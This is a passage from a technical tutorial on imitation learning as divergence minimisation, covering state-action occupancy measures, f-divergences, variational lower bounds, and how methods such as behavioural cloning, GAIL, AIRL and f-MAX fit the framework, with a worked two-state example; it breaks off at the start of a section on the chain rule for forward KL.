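# Imitation learning as divergence minimisation: matching state-action and state distributions

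## What does it mean to imitate by matching distributions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to act by copying recorded behaviour. To make a car keep its lane or a robot arm push a block, an engineer collects demonstrations from a person or an existing controller and trains a new controller to behave the same way. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the goal as approximating the demonstrator's rule for choosing actions from a dataset of its behaviour. Most papers call the demonstrator the "expert", and some call the field learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write down a numerical score for good behaviour, which is the hard part for many tasks.

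Anything that acts in an environment spends some share of its time in each situation taking each action, and these shares form a distribution. The demonstrator has one such distribution and the learner, the program being trained, has another. Imitating means bringing the learner's distribution close to the demonstrator's. Imitation learning methods were first developed separately, each with its own justification. In 2019, two groups working at the same time put many of them into this common form: Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. The methods differ mostly in how they measure closeness.

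### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A starting distribution p₀ gives the probability of each initial state, and a reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The demonstrator's policy is π_E and the learner's is π.

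The return of a run is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each reward is at most 1, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. J(π) is the expected return of policy π.

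Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return, typically by trying actions and observing the rewards. It needs a reward function, which can be a problem, as Abbeel and Ng showed using the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A competent driver trades off several things at once, and it may be difficult to specify exactly how much weight each should get, even if it is easy to record the driver.

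Behavioural cloning does not use a reward. It treats imitation as supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label. Its weakness, as Murphy explains, is that the training error is an average over states the demonstrator visited. Once the learner is running, its own actions determine which states come next, so a policy with a low error on the demonstrator's states may have a large error on the states it reaches itself.

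Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that cloning reproduces "how" the demonstrator acts, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for "why". Infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every such method needs a further principle to choose among them.

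*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) links these seemingly different activities. It proves that, for a broad family of inverse methods, inferring a reward and then optimising it amounts to looking for a policy whose distribution over states and actions is close to the demonstrator's (with a bonus for randomness in the policy). If we only want the policy, we can therefore skip inferring the reward.

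### State and state-action marginals

The distribution in question is the state-action marginal, also called the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all time steps from t = 0 onward. Each term is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, multiplied by γ^t, the discount that the return applies to rewards at that step. The factor 1 − γ makes ρ_π(s,a) sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Summing over actions alone gives the state marginal ρ_π(s), which is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s, and ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s).

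There is a more physical way to picture this. Run the policy, and after every step end the run with probability 1 − γ. Then ρ_π(s,a) is the probability that the last thing the agent did was take action a in state s. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a similar reading, in terms of trajectories of random, geometrically distributed length. (Some papers, Ho and Ermon's among them, leave out the factor 1 − γ, so that their marginals count expected discounted visits and add up to 1/(1 − γ). Only a constant changes.)

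An example with two states, A and B, and discount factor γ = 0.9 is small enough to work out by hand. Every run starts in A, where the agent can either stay or move to B. B is absorbing, so the only action there is to stay. The demonstrator always moves to B on the first step, while the learner moves with probability 0.5 at each step it spends in A.

The demonstrator is in A at step 0 and never again, so its state marginal is 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. The learner is still in A at step t with probability 0.5ᵗ, so its share of time in A is

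0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.182

which leaves about 0.818 for B. Splitting the time in A by action gives the state-action marginals:

| | Stay in A | Move from A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Learner | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 |

### Which marginals are possible, and whose are they?

A learner can't have just any distribution it likes. In the two-state world no policy spends 5% of its discounted time in A, because the first step is always there and the first step alone weighs 10%. The general version of this remark is a set of linear equations, the Bellman flow constraints, one for each state s:

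Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a'), with every ρ(s,a) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the time in state s. The right-hand side adds the runs that begin in s to the arrivals from any state, including s itself. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the constraints as keeping probability mass consistent with the transition probabilities. For state A and the learner above, the right-hand side is 0.1 for the start plus 0.9 × 0.091 for the stays, which comes to 0.182 and matches the left-hand side.

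If we fit a flexible density model to the demonstrator's data and then try to derive a policy from it, there may be no policy that produces the fitted distribution, as Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*. Training a policy directly and measuring the distribution it induces avoids this problem, because any distribution induced by a policy satisfies the constraints.

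For distributions that do satisfy the constraints, there is a clean result. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that each one is the marginal of the policy

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a'} ρ(s,a')

and Ho and Ermon took over the theorem in the form that this is the only policy with that marginal. In the toy case the formula gives the learner's probability of moving as 0.091/0.182, or 0.5.

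The proof is short. Fix a policy π and consider the stricter equations in which π splits the flow into each state among the actions:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × [(1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a')]

Substituting the definition of π's marginal shows that it solves these equations. It is the only solution, because each state-action pair passes on only a fraction γ < 1 of its mass, which makes the linear system invertible. If some ρ satisfies the flow constraints, we can define π by the division above. The bracket then equals the total time in s, so ρ solves the stricter equations for this π and must be its marginal. Any policy with marginal ρ must also satisfy the same division.

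So one can think about marginals instead of policies and lose nothing, or almost nothing. There are two qualifications.

The first concerns states with zero mass, where the division is 0/0. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes for the finite-horizon version that any action in such a state leaves the marginal unchanged. If B offered two actions, for example, a policy that never leaves A would have the same marginal whatever its rule for B. A perfect match therefore determines the learner's behaviour only in states the demonstrator visits.

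The theorem also covers only stationary policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone. Suppose a demonstrator tosses a fair coin once, before the run, and then either always moves or always stays. Its marginal is the average of the two: 0.5 on staying, 0.05 on moving and 0.45 on B. The stationary policy with that marginal moves with probability 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Syed and colleagues proved that this replacement always earns the same expected return as the mixture. But the demonstrator leaves A immediately in half of its runs and never leaves in the other half, while the stationary policy spends eleven steps in A on average and then leaves. Matching the marginal therefore reproduces average time use, but not necessarily the pattern of individual runs.

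That averaging trick works because the constraints are linear, so any average of valid marginals is also valid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the set of valid marginals as a convex polytope with the deterministic policies at its corners. In the two-state world, the set is a line segment with "always move" at one end and "always stay" at the other. Minimising an f-divergence (defined below) over such a set is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. This is not guaranteed when searching over the weights of a neural network that represents the policy.

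State marginals on their own are less informative: as Ghasemipour and colleagues observe, two different policies can share the same one.

### Measuring the mismatch

What remains is to choose a measure of closeness. The family that covers most imitation methods is the f-divergence. Let u(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a) be the density ratio, where ρ_E is the demonstrator's marginal. It is above 1 where the demonstrator goes more often than the learner and below 1 where it goes less often. Pick a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average f(u) under the learner's marginal:

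D_f(ρ_E || ρ_π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) f(u(s,a))

When the two marginals agree, u is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. When they disagree, u is too high in some places and too low in others, but (as long as the learner goes everywhere the demonstrator does) it still averages to 1. Since f is convex, the average of f(u) can't be less than f(1), so the divergence is never negative. The choice of f settles how much each kind of disagreement costs. Four choices come up constantly:

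- **Forward KL**, KL(ρ_E || ρ_π), has f(u) = u log u. KL is short for Kullback-Leibler. Written out, it is the average of log(ρ_E/ρ_π) under the demonstrator's marginal.
- **Reverse KL**, KL(ρ_π || ρ_E), has f(u) = −log u. It is the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) under the learner's marginal.
- **Jensen-Shannon** has f(u) = ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)]. It compares each marginal with the midpoint of the two and averages the two KL divergences that result.
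- **Total variation** (TV) has f(u) = ½|u − 1|. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the marginals, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Conventions vary between papers, so they are worth checking. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, put the learner's distribution first, which swaps the two KLs, and they omit the ½ from their f for Jensen-Shannon. Omitting the ½ doubles the value but doesn't change where the minimum is, whereas swapping the KLs changes the objective.

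In the toy case, the absolute differences between the state-action marginals in the table are 0.091, 0.009 and 0.082, so total variation is half their sum, about 0.091. The demonstrator's share is exactly 1.1 times the learner's both on moving and in B, so forward KL, in natural logarithms, is 0.1 log 1.1 + 0.9 log 1.1 = log 1.1, about 0.095. The pair "stay in A" contributes nothing to forward KL, which averages over what the demonstrator does, because the demonstrator never stays in A.

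Reverse KL averages over the learner's state-action pairs, including the one where it stays, which the expert never does. That pair contributes 0.091 × log(0.091/0), so the whole divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite for a learner that stayed one time in a thousand. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite because the midpoint distribution has mass wherever either marginal does. Here it is about 0.033, against a maximum of log 2, or about 0.693.

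The problem here comes entirely from the actions. If we compare only the state marginals, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.182, 0.818), reverse KL is just 0.031, because both policies visit both states. Forward KL falls to 0.026 and total variation to 0.082. Ignoring actions can never increase an f-divergence.

All of this assumes that the marginals are known explicitly. In a real task, an algorithm has only samples from each and must estimate u from them, usually by training a classifier to predict which marginal a sample came from.

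### What a mismatch costs in reward

Why should anyone who cares about performance want the marginals to match? Because the return depends on the policy only through its marginal. Take the expected return, group the terms by state and action instead of by time step, and it becomes

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a)

This is the average reward under the marginal, divided by 1 − γ. The gap between demonstrator and learner is then

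J(π_E) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_{s,a} [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)] r(s,a)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The positive differences in the bracket add up to the total variation, and so do the negative ones, with the sign reversed. The worst reward function for the learner pays 1 wherever the demonstrator goes more often and 0 everywhere else, and the gap is then TV/(1 − γ). No reward function can do more damage:

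|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ TV(ρ_E, ρ_π)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a total variation of 0.05, the learner loses at most 5 points of return out of a possible 100. The maximum return is 1/(1 − γ), so total variation is the largest share of it that the learner can lose through the mismatch. Rafailov and colleagues state the bound with the largest reward, R_max, in the numerator. Xu and colleagues use 2R_max because they let rewards run from −R_max to R_max, which doubles the range.

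In the toy case the bound is 0.091/0.1, or about 0.91 points out of 10. With a reward of 1 for moving and for being in B, the demonstrator scores 10 and the learner about 9.09, so the gap equals the bound. If only being in B is rewarded, the scores are 9 and 8.18. If only being in A is rewarded, the learner scores higher, with 1.82 against the demonstrator's 1. The bound limits the difference in either direction and doesn't assume the demonstrator is any good.

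The result is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the reward function. A learner whose marginal is nearly identical to the demonstrator's earns nearly as much reward under any reward function that depends only on the states and actions being compared, provided that the environment stays the same. The guarantee depends heavily on these two conditions.

Guarantees for the other divergences follow from inequalities that relate them to total variation (TV). By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of KL/2, with KL in either direction, and Xu and colleagues derive that TV is at most the square root of twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Because of the square roots, a small divergence can still allow a much larger TV. For example, KL must be 0.005 or less to guarantee a TV of at most 0.05. For the two-state learner, forward KL guarantees only that TV is below 0.22, while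 the actual TV is 0.091. Reverse KL is infinite for this learner, so it guarantees nothing, even though the learner can lose at most a tenth of a point for every point the demonstrator could earn.

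## How do adversarial methods minimise a divergence from samples alone?

With only sampled runs of the demonstrator and the learner, we don't know the density ratio u at any point, so we can't average f(u) directly. But ρ_π times u is ρ_E, so if f were a straight line in u, we could estimate its average from samples of the two marginals without knowing u. Adversarial methods therefore use straight lines that touch f from below.

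### A lower bound made of two averages

A convex curve never dips below its tangents. The tangent to f with slope t has height tu − f*(t) at the point u, where

f*(t) = sup_u {tu − f(u)}

is the convex conjugate of f. (The supremum, "sup", is the largest value that the expression reaches or approaches. Geometrically, −f*(t) is the height at which the tangent crosses the vertical axis.) So f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t) for any slope t, with equality when t is the slope of f at u itself, f'(u).

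Now pick a slope for every state-action pair and call this choice T(s,a). Multiply the inequality by ρ_π(s,a), sum over all pairs, and the unknown ratio disappears:

D_f(ρ_E || ρ_π) ≥ E_{ρ_E}[T(s,a)] − E_{ρ_π}[f*(T(s,a))]

E is the average under the marginal in its subscript, and we can estimate both averages from samples. T can be any function, such as a neural network, and training it to increase the right-hand side tightens the estimate. The best T is f'(u).

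Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, built an estimator on this bound. They proved that it is exact precisely when the class of functions that T comes from contains a slope of f at u. For the four divergences used here, the ingredients are:

| Divergence | f*(t) | Best T |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | exp(t − 1) | 1 + log u |
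| Reverse KL | −1 − log(−t), for t < 0 | −1/u |
| Jensen-Shannon | −½ log(2 − exp(2t)), for t < ½ log 2 | ½ log(2u/(u + 1)) |
| Total variation | t, for t between −½ and ½ | ½ where u > 1, −½ where u < 1 |

In the two-state world, where forward KL was about 0.095, suppose T starts at 1 everywhere, which would be right if the marginals agreed. The bound is then 1 − 1 = 0. Lowering T to 0 on "stay in A", a pair the demonstrator never visits, doesn't change the average under ρ_E, but it reduces the average of f*(T) under ρ_π to 0.909 + 0.091 × e⁻¹, or about 0.943, so the bound rises to 0.057. Lowering T on that pair without limit and raising it to 1 + log 1.1 on the other two brings the bound to the exact forward KL, 0.095.

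Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, turned the estimator into a training method. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a network that produces samples with a classifier trained to tell them from real ones. Nowozin and colleagues showed that the original GAN objective is the bound above for one particular f, which gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence up to constants, and that other choices of f also yield training objectives. They then fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves by minimising each of five divergences, and compared the final value of the bound with the smallest divergence they could find by numerical integration. The bound was lower every time, by 1% for forward KL and by about 10% for the Jeffreys divergence, which combines the two KLs.

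### A classifier in place of T

Fitting T directly can be awkward. For reverse KL it has to be negative everywhere, and its best value runs off to minus infinity as u approaches 0. An ordinary binary classifier gets around this. Train D(s,a) to output the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, using equal numbers of pairs from each side and the usual cross-entropy loss. At each pair, training then maximises

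ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

and setting the derivative to zero gives D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = u/(1 + u). The classifier's logit, log(D/(1 − D)), is the number it computes before squashing it into a probability. At the optimum it equals log u.

In the two-state world, the ideal D is 0 for staying in A and 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, for the other two pairs. If the expert and the learner contribute different numbers of samples, the logit of D is off by a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the sample sizes (Arenz and Neumann, 2020, *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*).

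The same classifier therefore works for every f-divergence, since we can exponentiate its logit to estimate u and insert the estimate into f'. Shannon (2020) gives a further, numerical reason for this approach in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*. When we fit T with the reverse KL bound, the updates from demonstrator samples carry a factor of 1/u, which is very large wherever the current estimate of u is wrongly close to zero. The corresponding factor for cross-entropy is bounded. Shannon suggests combining the two by using a Jensen-Shannon update for the classifier and a reverse KL update for the generator.

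### The f-MAX loop

A GAN's samples are usually a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the gradient can pass straight through them. In imitation learning, the samples come out of an environment that the algorithm can run but not differentiate. Reinforcement learning is designed for this situation. Once we fix T, only the average of f*(T) under ρ_π depends on the policy, and multiplying that average by 1/(1 − γ) gives an expected return. Lowering the bound is therefore the same as raising the return for the reward

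r(s,a) = f*(T(s,a))

Ghasemipour and colleagues call the resulting procedure f-MAX:

1. Run the current policy and collect state-action pairs.
2. Train T on these pairs and the demonstrator's, to raise the bound.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward f*(T).
4. Start again with the new policy.

For reverse KL, the reward is f*(−1/u) = log u − 1, which is the classifier's logit minus 1. Ke and colleagues arrived at nearly the same algorithm, called f-VIM, but with a single policy-gradient step in place of step 3. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents this loop, with a cross-entropy classifier and a separate reward assignment function that turns the estimated ratio into a reward.

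Ke and colleagues ultimately want to match the distribution of whole trajectories. They prove that the divergence between state-action marginals is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions. f-VIM therefore minimises a lower bound on the marginal divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the trajectory divergence. For the coin-tossing demonstrator and the stationary policy with the same marginal, only the trajectory divergence is above zero.

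### Why T can stay fixed while the policy changes

Step 3 treats T as a given function of s and a. But the best T is f'(u), and u depends on the policy, so the policy gradient seems to be missing a term.

The bound and the divergence have the same gradient at the current policy, provided that T was the best choice for that policy. Call the current policy π₀, the best T for it T₀, and the right-hand side of the bound F(π,T). Because F is a lower bound, the gap D_f(ρ_E || ρ_π) − F(π,T₀) can't be negative for any policy, and at π₀ it is zero. A smooth function that is never negative has zero slope wherever it equals zero, so the gap has zero gradient at π₀ and the two gradients match. This is an envelope argument, and Shannon calls the result the gradient matching property.

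*MonoFlow* (2023) differentiates D_f with respect to the second distribution's mass at a point and obtains f(u) − u f'(u). At T = f'(u), the conjugate f*(T) equals u f'(u) − f(u), the negative of this derivative. The reward f*(T) is therefore the rate at which the divergence falls as the learner adds mass at that point. *Probability Functional Descent* (2019) treats GAN discriminators generally as approximations to this kind of derivative.

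In the two-state world, where the learner moves with probability m, the slopes of the forward KL and the average reward are equal in size and opposite in sign at m = 0.5. The forward KL is log(0.9 + 0.1/m), which has slope −0.364 at that point. The reward fitted there is u, which is 0 for staying in A and 1.1 for the other pairs. With that reward held fixed, the average reward is 1.1m/(0.1 + 0.9m), which has slope +0.364.

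In the f-MAX paper, Ghasemipour and colleagues write that f-MAX can't handle forward KL, because the average of f*(T) under the learner's marginal then equals the average of u, which is always 1, leaving "no signal" for the policy. However, the average stays at 1 only if we refit T after every change to the policy. If we hold T at its fit for m = 0.5, raising m to 0.6 lifts the average reward from 1 to 1.03. Their footnote extends the claim to f-GAN, but Nowozin and colleagues had already trained f-GAN with forward KL and obtained a bell curve with mean 1.03, when the best possible fit has mean 1.01. Forward KL therefore does give the policy a gradient, although a reward of u is difficult to use in practice because it can become huge in places the learner rarely visits.

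The more serious limitation is that the gradients agree only at π₀. Suppose the demonstrator moves with probability 0.5 and the learner with probability 0.8. The learner stays in A too rarely, so u is 3.73 for staying and 0.93 for the other pairs. If we run reinforcement learning to convergence on the reward log u, the learner never leaves A, and its total variation from the demonstrator rises from 0.07 to 0.91. The next discriminator will penalise staying, and the learner may swing back just as far. Arenz and Neumann stress that the reward is specific to the current policy and becomes invalid if the policy changes too greedily.

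Ghasemipour and colleagues state that f-MAX reaches an exact match if step 2 finds the optimal T every time, and they borrow a proof from the original GAN paper. That proof assumes small updates and works directly with distributions, where the divergence is convex. This convexity doesn't carry over to the weights of a neural network policy. Nowozin and colleagues prove a weaker result for networks, which is that their one-step training method converges if it starts near a saddle point around which the objective is strongly convex in the generator's weights and strongly concave in the discriminator's.

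### The older route through inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon reached the same kind of loop in 2016 by starting from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They work with a cost c(s,a), the negative of a reward, and with the causal entropy H(π), the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s). It is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. Their version of IRL chooses the cost function that maximises

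−ψ(c) + min_π {E_π[c] − H(π)} − E_{π_E}[c]

where E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of running π. The formula favours costs under which the demonstrator does well compared with the best alternative policy, when that alternative also gets credit for entropy. The function ψ is a convex penalty on cost functions, and its purpose is to prevent overfitting. Reinforcement learning on the chosen cost then finds the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π).

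Ho and Ermon proved that the policy at the end of this two-stage process is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

As before, ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, but ψ is now a function of a whole cost table c. The value ψ*(x) is the largest value of Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c) over all c.

For the proof, consider the expression

L(ρ,c) = Σ_{s,a} [ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)] c(s,a) − ψ(c) − H(ρ)

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the policy with marginal ρ. IRL minimises L over ρ for each cost and then picks the cost with the highest minimum. Marginal matching does it in the opposite order: the maximum over c turns the first two terms into ψ*(ρ − ρ_E), and the policy then minimises the result. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the valid marginals form a compact convex set, so a standard minimax theorem says that the order makes no difference. Both procedures end at the same saddle point. Because the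 entropy is strictly concave in ρ, only one marginal minimises L for the chosen cost, and only one policy has that marginal.

The meaning is clearest when ψ is constant, so that no cost function is preferred to any other. Any mismatch between ρ_π and ρ_E then makes ψ* infinite, since c can grow without limit where they differ. The problem reduces to maximising entropy subject to the constraint ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for each state-action pair. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. They rise where the learner spends more time than the demonstrator and fall where it spends less. In this sense, IRL is the dual of marginal matching. Older IRL algorithms performed dual ascent with a very compute-intensive inner step, solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment of the costs.

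(If the demonstrator never takes some action, the match is only a limit. Under finite costs, the entropy term keeps the probability of every action above zero, so in the two-state world the cost of staying in A has to grow forever.)

Ho and Ermon warn against using the constant ψ in practice. In a large environment, the ρ_E measured from a finite set of demonstrations is exactly zero for most state-action pairs. Exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting any of these pairs, only because the demonstrations didn't include them. It would also impose one constraint for every state-action pair.

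### From apprenticeship learning to GAIL

Other choices of ψ recover known algorithms. If ψ is 0 for costs in a class C and infinite for all others, then ψ* is the largest amount by which the learner's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's for any cost in C. Apprenticeship learning minimises this amount. Abbeel and Ng's class contains the weighted sums of hand-chosen features whose weight vector has length at most 1, which makes ψ* the Euclidean distance between the average features of the learner and the demonstrator. Syed and colleagues used weighted averages of the features instead, which makes ψ* the largest excess cost on any single feature.

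These classes are small enough to scale to large problems, but a learner can satisfy them without imitating the expert. If speed is the only feature, a driver who alternates evenly between 40 and 60 matches the average speed of one who holds 50.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) allows any cost function that is negative everywhere. Its ψ averages −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the demonstrator's pairs. Substituting c = log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1, makes the conjugate equal to

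max_D {E_{ρ_E}[log D] + E_{ρ_π}[log(1 − D)]}

which is the cross-entropy objective of the classifier above. Its maximum is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability of "learner", so their formulas have D and 1 − D exchanged.)

GAIL alternates between one gradient step on the classifier and one policy step that lowers the expected cost log(1 − D), with an optional entropy bonus. For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over visited states. They chose it to guard against noisy gradients, but the limit also helps keep the policy near the point where the fixed classifier gives the right gradient.

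They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies that TRPO had trained on the true reward. Each recorded trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for three of the tasks, with the smallest dataset for each:

| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
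| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Feature matching is apprenticeship learning with Abbeel and Ng's cost class, and on Ant it did far worse than acting at random. GAIL did worse than both behavioural cloning and a random policy on Reacher, a simple arm task. With four trajectories it scored −67, against −11 for behavioural cloning and −43 for the random policy. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, taking 25 million state-action pairs on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon describe this as comparable to what TRPO needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

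f-MAX fits the same framework. Ghasemipour and colleagues set ψ(c) to the average of f*(c) − c over the demonstrator's pairs. The −c cancels the demonstrator's half of Σ(ρ_π − ρ_E)c, leaving

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_c {E_{ρ_π}[c] − E_{ρ_E}[f*(c)]} = D_f(ρ_π || ρ_E)

This is the variational bound with the marginals swapped. The f-MAX loop minimises D_f(ρ_E || ρ_π), so f(u) = u log u gives forward KL in the loop and reverse KL in the regulariser. Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, so the swap doesn't change it. For other divergences, replacing f(u) with u f(1/u) swaps the arguments back. If we make that replacement in the regulariser, the optimal reward −c is f*(T) for the original f. The two routes then give the learner the same reward, apart from the entropy bonus.

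### What the derivation takes for granted

An average under ρ_π can be converted to a return for discounted runs and, with a different constant, for runs of a fixed length. The conversion can fail if the policy affects when a run ends, as when a walking robot's run stops because the robot falls. Adding a constant to the reward can then change which policy is best. Under the reverse KL reward, a perfect learner earns log 1 − 1 = −1 per step, so it could do better by ending the run early. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, which favours long runs whether or not they look like the demonstrations. One remedy is to treat "the run has ended" as a state with its own reward.

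Discounting causes a smaller discrepancy. Zhang and Stadie (2022) note in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* that sampled trajectories don't follow the discounted distribution. A classifier trained with equal weight on all recorded steps compares undiscounted shares of time, while the policy step usually maximises a discounted return.

The envelope argument needs the best T, so the class of functions must contain it. If it doesn't, the learner minimises an underestimate of the divergence. If T can only be constant, for example, the bound is at most 0 for every policy, however bad. A small bound therefore guarantees a small divergence only if the discriminator is good. Ghasemipour and colleagues cite findings that sample-based lower bounds can seriously underestimate KL, and prefer to estimate the ratio with a classifier and insert it into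 the divergence. They say they know of no formal bounds on the quality of those estimates either.

Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which an estimated ratio converges to the true one. For their KL estimator, the divergence must be finite, and the function class must contain the true ratio without being too large. Convergence can be slow in high dimensions. For ratios with smoothness α in d dimensions, where α must exceed d/2, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(d+2α)) with n samples. A HalfCheetah observation and action together have 23 dimensions, so even with α = 12, halving the error takes about 15 times as much data. The theory also assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run are dependent.

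The two marginals also have to overlap. If they don't, a perfect classifier exists, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of log 2, and small changes to the policy don't change it. Shannon describes the same problem for image generators whose outputs fill only a thin slice of the space of images, and recommends adding noise to the output. Policies with random actions already have some of this protection. A separate problem is that no samples constrain the classifier in regions that neither the learner nor the demonstrator visits. The reward there is an extrapolation, and a policy update can send the learner into such a region.

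Four HalfCheetah trajectories supply only about 200 points in a continuous 23-dimensional space. The learner will almost never hit one of these points exactly, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could memorise them and label everything else "learner". GAIL's ψ doesn't remove the problem that Ho and Ermon saw in exact matching, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the recorded points is also smallest when the learner reproduces only those points. Generalisation is possible because practical classifiers are too smooth to single out individual points. The function class must therefore be rich enough to represent u but not rich enough to memorise the data, and the theory doesn't determine where that balance lies for a neural network. In their experiments, Ghasemipour and colleagues limited the classifier's logits to between −10 and 10 and penalised steep gradients, tuning the strength of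 the penalty separately for each task and dataset size.

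## Which divergence does each imitation method minimise?

The f-MAX loop minimises whichever f-divergence we choose, but most imitation methods came with a loss function of their own. Ghasemipour and colleagues worked out what the best-known ones amount to:

| Method | What it minimises | What it needs besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Forward KL between the two policies' action choices, averaged over the demonstrator's states | Nothing |
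| DAgger | The same, averaged over the states that all policies so far have visited | The environment, and a demonstrator who can label new states |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between state-action marginals, minus λ times the policy's entropy | The environment |
| AIRL | Reverse KL between state-action marginals | The environment |
| f-MAX | Any chosen f-divergence between state-action marginals | The environment |

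Behavioural cloning minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. This average equals KL(π_E(·|s) || π(·|s)), averaged over the demonstrator's states, plus the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which the learner can't affect.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains by supervised learning. In the simplest version, the demonstrator acts as the first policy, so the first round of training is behavioural cloning. Only the mix of states changes between rounds, while the loss stays the same.

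The GAIL row follows from Ho and Ermon's derivation. When λ > 0, GAIL's entropy term makes the learner slightly more random than the demonstrator, because at an exact match the Jensen-Shannon divergence has zero gradient but the entropy usually doesn't. An entropy bonus in the reinforcement learning step has the same effect in the other adversarial methods, and Ghasemipour and colleagues used one in their experiments.

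AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It alternates between a classifier and a policy as GAIL does, but the learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D). For an optimal classifier, the divergence takes three lines to derive:

D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π)

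E_{ρ_π}[log(ρ_E/ρ_π)] = −KL(ρ_π || ρ_E)

The learner's average reward is the negative of the reverse KL. By the envelope argument, a small policy step that raises this reward, with the classifier held fixed, also lowers the divergence. f-MAX with f(u) = −log u gives the same reward minus 1. (Ghasemipour and colleagues also built a forward KL counterpart, FAIRL, by changing only the reward formula.)

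### What cloning leaves out

A state-action marginal is a state marginal times a policy, so the logarithm of the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π splits into a sum. Averaging it under the demonstrator's marginal gives the chain rule for forward KL:

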